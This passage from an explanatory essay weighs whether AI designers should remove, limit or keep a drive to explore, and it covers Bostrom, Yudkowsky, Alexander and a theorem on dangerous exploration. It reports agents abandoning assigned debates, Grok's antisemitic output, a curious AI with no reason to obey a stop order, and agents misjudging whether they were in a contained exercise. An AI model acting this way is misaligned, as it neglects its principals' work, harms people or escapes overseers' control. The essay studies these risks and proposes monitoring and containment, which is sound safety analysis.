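The runs without a folder show that the agent can do the task. The drop to 40 per cent shows that the agent spends actions on the folder that it needed for the task. It mostly ignores a folder it already knows, so novelty draws it rather than a habit of opening folders. With 200 actions, the agent explores just as much and still finishes the task, which would count as harmless persistence.

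Researchers would also have to rule out confusion. They could copy a run at the moment the agent opens the folder, and ask the copy what its task is and whether the folder will help. If the copy answers that the folder might contain instructions, the agent has misunderstood. A correct answer is not enough to rule out confusion, so researchers should also record whether the agent goes back to work after a reminder.

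Something like crowding out can happen when people ask agents to be creative. Kozobarich describes TerraLingua, a study of agents that had to gather resources in a simulated world. When the researchers encouraged the agents to be creative and make new things, the agents made more at first but neglected navigation and resource gathering, and their society became less stable. Because the prompt asked for creativity, this doesn't show that the agents had a drive of their own.

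In the Village, the debate week comes closest to meeting the test. The agents had shown they could debate, and an organiser repeatedly reminded them to, but they turned to bug reports. However, they seem to have believed the bugs were real, and may have been trying to fix what they thought was stopping them from working. AI Digest has released the full transcripts to researchers, who could check what the agents wrote just before they left the debates and count their actions on bugs that did not affect debating.

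## Should designers remove, limit or keep a drive to explore?

No experiment has clearly shown a language-model agent neglecting work it understood because something else interested it more. The debate over what designers should do about curiosity is therefore mostly about future systems, and relies more on arguments than on measurements. Some writers think advanced AI would need curiosity, or that a future without it would be poorer, while others think curiosity would make such systems dangerous.

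### Curiosity at the start of training

Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that works on the same principles as the brain. Such a system would have one part that learns and another that steers the learning with built-in drives. Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three categories:

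- **Plausibly essential for general intelligence:** for example, curiosity.
- **Other human drives:** for example, kindness to friends.
- **Anything else a programmer might invent:** for example, a drive to predict stock prices correctly.

A developer who wants a capable system might have to give it curiosity but could leave out kindness. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have radically non-human and dangerous motivations unless people work to prevent this.

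Byrnes also thinks that such a system needs a curiosity drive early in training, but that developers can probably turn it off eventually. A system that knows nothing can't judge which information will be useful, so it needs another reason to explore. Once it knows a lot about the world, it can look for information that it expects to help with its work.

Curiosity may be hard to turn off. Habits trained by a curiosity reward may persist after the reward is removed. Curiosity might also come from how the agent's learning system is organised rather than from a separate drive, in which case there would be nothing separate to switch off. The argument that an agent needs curiosity is weaker for language models, which start with knowledge from an enormous amount of human writing. Branwen's point that existing data can substitute for curiosity fits them better than systems that learn from scratch.

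### Would a capable AI get bored?

If a knowledgeable AI can explore purely as a means to an end, it could be highly capable without loving novelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that it would be a serious loss if such minds shaped the future. The essay ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but people now want novelty for its own sake.

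Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would use a lot of its resources to look for better ways to make them. As it found fewer improvements, it would search less and make more paperclips, always by the best method it knew. It would never tire of repeating that method, because doing so would be the most efficient way to make paperclips.

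Yudkowsky counts an experience as novel only if it offers something new to learn, so slightly changing the colours in a video game doesn't make a level new. A reward for learning progress comes closer to this idea than a visit count that treats every slightly different screen as new. A designer who wanted an AI to dislike repetition as humans do could not rely on a simple novelty bonus.

One objection is that any efficient searcher in a large, mostly unexplored world would avoid repeating its searches, and so would act much as if it were bored. The paperclip maker stops exploring only because it has no better methods left to find. This is a good reason to expect capable AI to explore for a long time, but it doesn't show that the AI would continue once exploring stopped being useful. Commenters on the essay also doubted that the human taste for novelty is as general as Yudkowsky suggests,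 since many people are happy to repeat what works, or to play the same racing game thousands of times.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about the value of novelty, it doesn't follow that every AI needs a drive to explore. An AI could help people find the novelty they enjoy without wanting any itself.

### Would competition eliminate play?

Designers might also lose the choice if competition favours agents that never play. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a future in which AI systems and digital copies of human minds can reproduce almost instantly. In a scenario called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the most successful are those that do nothing but repetitive work. Games, art, friendship and other activities that people enjoy for their own sake become rare or disappear. Bostrom argues that we have no good reason to be confident that this won't happen, though he does not predict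 that it will.

Players could become a smaller share of the population even while their numbers grow. Suppose a group of workers and a group of players start at the same size. The workers double in number every month, while the players grow by 80 per cent because they spend some of their time on games. After 20 months there are over 100,000 times as many players as at the start, but they make up only about 11 per cent of the population. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the workers would be using resources that the players could have put to more meaningful use.

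Bostrom considers whether play could survive as a display. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, and time spent on poetry or sport might likewise show that an agent has ability to spare. But many displays in nature attract mates, which agents that copy themselves don't need. An auditor could also inspect an agent directly, which would take fewer resources than a display. And a display may have no value in itself, since people also show off by destroying their own property.

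The animal evidence suggests a stronger objection, that play may be worth the resources it uses. It was for young animals in Mallpress and Špinka's model, and the island agents' discoveries later helped them with assigned goals. Competition would then preserve only useful play, and only until another method taught the same skills with fewer resources. Copying a trained agent might be one such method.

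Bostrom proposes changing which agents succeed, for example by taxing non-stop work and subsidising agents that live fuller lives. A single country could not do this safely, because less generous rivals would overtake it. Bostrom therefore argues for a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. This is drastic, and Bostrom concedes that alliances between playful and hard-working agents might protect the playful ones without it, though only after a damaging and risky conflict.

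This argument gives a reason to protect play in beings that can enjoy it. Bostrom notes that most people would value an artificial mind for its own sake only if they thought it could be conscious. In an agent without experiences, a drive to explore would matter only for its effects on others.

### The claim that a curious AI would be safe

In July 2023, at an online event about his company xAI, Elon Musk said that a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI is probably the safest approach. He argued that to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023), and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity.

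Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, quotes a further reason for the plan, that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Alexander shares that concern but rejects the plan. He argues that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to compare it with the other half. It might also learn all it wanted about people and move on, or study simulations of them that take fewer resources.

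A defender of Musk's plan could answer that living people keep producing new things to learn about, while a simulation might miss what makes them interesting. This would give a curious AI a reason to keep people alive, but not to keep them healthy or free. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that cared about truth above all else would have better uses for the resources they need.

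Alexander also doubts that developers could train the right kind of curiosity. Suppose they reward an AI for curious-looking behaviour, and it finds lost cities in Guatemala and studies the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it may have learned to seek complexity, and might prefer random noise to people. The noisy-TV problem is a small, real example of a curiosity reward that favours noise.

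The supplement cites xAI's chatbot Grok as evidence that nobody can give an AI exact desires. After xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that an instruction can have very different effects from those intended, but it reveals little about a trained drive to explore.

Alexander would start with AI that follows orders, because people can take an order back. If they order an obedient AI to be curious and it starts doing harm, they can tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose basic goal is curiosity has no reason to comply. This only works if the AI reliably obeys, a problem Alexander considers unsolved and more urgent than choosing a long-term goal.

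### Why trying everything is dangerous

Alexander's examples are speculative, but there is also a mathematical result about dangerous exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that live in a single world without restarts and receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent's value is its expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

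best possible value from here − agent's value from here

The words "from here" make this a weak requirement. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it because no other action would do better.

The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way of acting that brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then either cause any given event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to harm itself.

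The proof works by showing that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it presses a red button ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another possible environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but an 11th press there would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped at ten would never become optimal in that environment, so an agent with the guarantee has to keep pressing the button. If each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500.

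Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. Both results hold for any event, so they would still apply if the button deleted a hospital's records.

The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, and it could come long after anyone has stopped running the agent. The theorem covers only agents with a guarantee for every computable environment, which ordinary trained networks lack. The danger is the same whether an agent with this guarantee values exploration for its own sake or explores only to earn more reward later, so removing a drive to explore would not help if the guarantee remained.

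An agent can avoid this fate by accepting that it may miss something. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, may stop exploring for this reason. In a simplified example, a known action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step has a value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1 per cent. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the known action.

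Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run it hands over control less and less often, and does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where some squares held traps. An agent that fell into one received a penalty of 30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than its mentor, while three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal explored until they fell into traps.

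Mentee's exploration is safe only if its mentor is safe. Even then, Mentee could destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly concluded that a dangerous action was a good one.

### Play in safe places

Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cloos and colleagues also suggest a childhood for AI agents, with time to play in a simulated world before starting work. These researchers would strengthen the agents' tendency to play, perhaps with curiosity rewards during training.

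They also recognise that play conflicts with following instructions, because an agent that starts its own activities may be harder to oversee. They advise letting agents play in suitable settings, with extra monitoring and containment, and having them follow instructions strictly everywhere else, such as when the agent is a car on the road or a robot in a factory.

This plan requires the agent to know where it is. A playing agent could get this wrong, as Claude models did in the security exercises that Anthropic assessed. The barriers around a playground therefore have to work even when the agent is wrong about being inside one.

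### Comparing the options

Designers can combine these approaches, since each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Option | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the drive | The agent may miss discoveries that nobody thought to ask for | Harmful exploration in pursuit of the task |
| Let a curiosity reward fade | Extra training, and a risk of ending exploration too soon | Habits that outlast the reward |
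| Separate play from work | Time and computing power spent without assigned results | False beliefs that the agent carries into its work |
| Contain exploration | Building and guarding a realistic world | What the agent does after it leaves |

**Removal** makes most sense for agents that do familiar work, where the useful information is already known. Designers still have to avoid suppressing exploration that the task requires. In the grid experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues, a small penalty for wrong steps stopped agents from finding a path they needed. Removal would also not have prevented the security incidents, because those models were pursuing their assigned tasks.

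Letting exploration fade reduces the danger only if it fades fast enough. Suppose an agent presses the red button with probability 1/t at step t, and each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. Over a million steps it presses about 14 times on average, which gives it a 13 per cent chance of being destroyed, and this chance rises towards certainty if it runs forever. If the probability is 1/t² instead, it presses fewer than two times on average however long it runs, and its total risk stays below 2 per cent. But because it eventually stops trying the button, it is no longer guaranteed to become optimal everywhere.

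**Separate play periods** are easier to arrange if the software learns task value and curiosity value separately, as in Morere and Ramos's method. With language-model agents, one agent could explore and another could use its notes at work. The second agent would get the knowledge without needing the same motives, but it would also get any mistakes in the notes. Cloos and colleagues suggest having agents share their discoveries. This could expose such mistakes, because different agents tended to record different ones.

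Containment is useful whatever the agent's motive, but an agent can learn from a simulation only what the designers put into it, deliberately or not. On the island, a thrown block gained 35 per cent of the agent's own velocity. In the real world the block would gain all of that velocity, so a robot that relied on the island's rule would miss its target. Some exploration therefore has to take place outside the simulation. Developers could leave that exploration to a trusted person, as Cohen and colleagues propose, but this would take up the person's time and rule out any discovery that the person would never risk trying to make.
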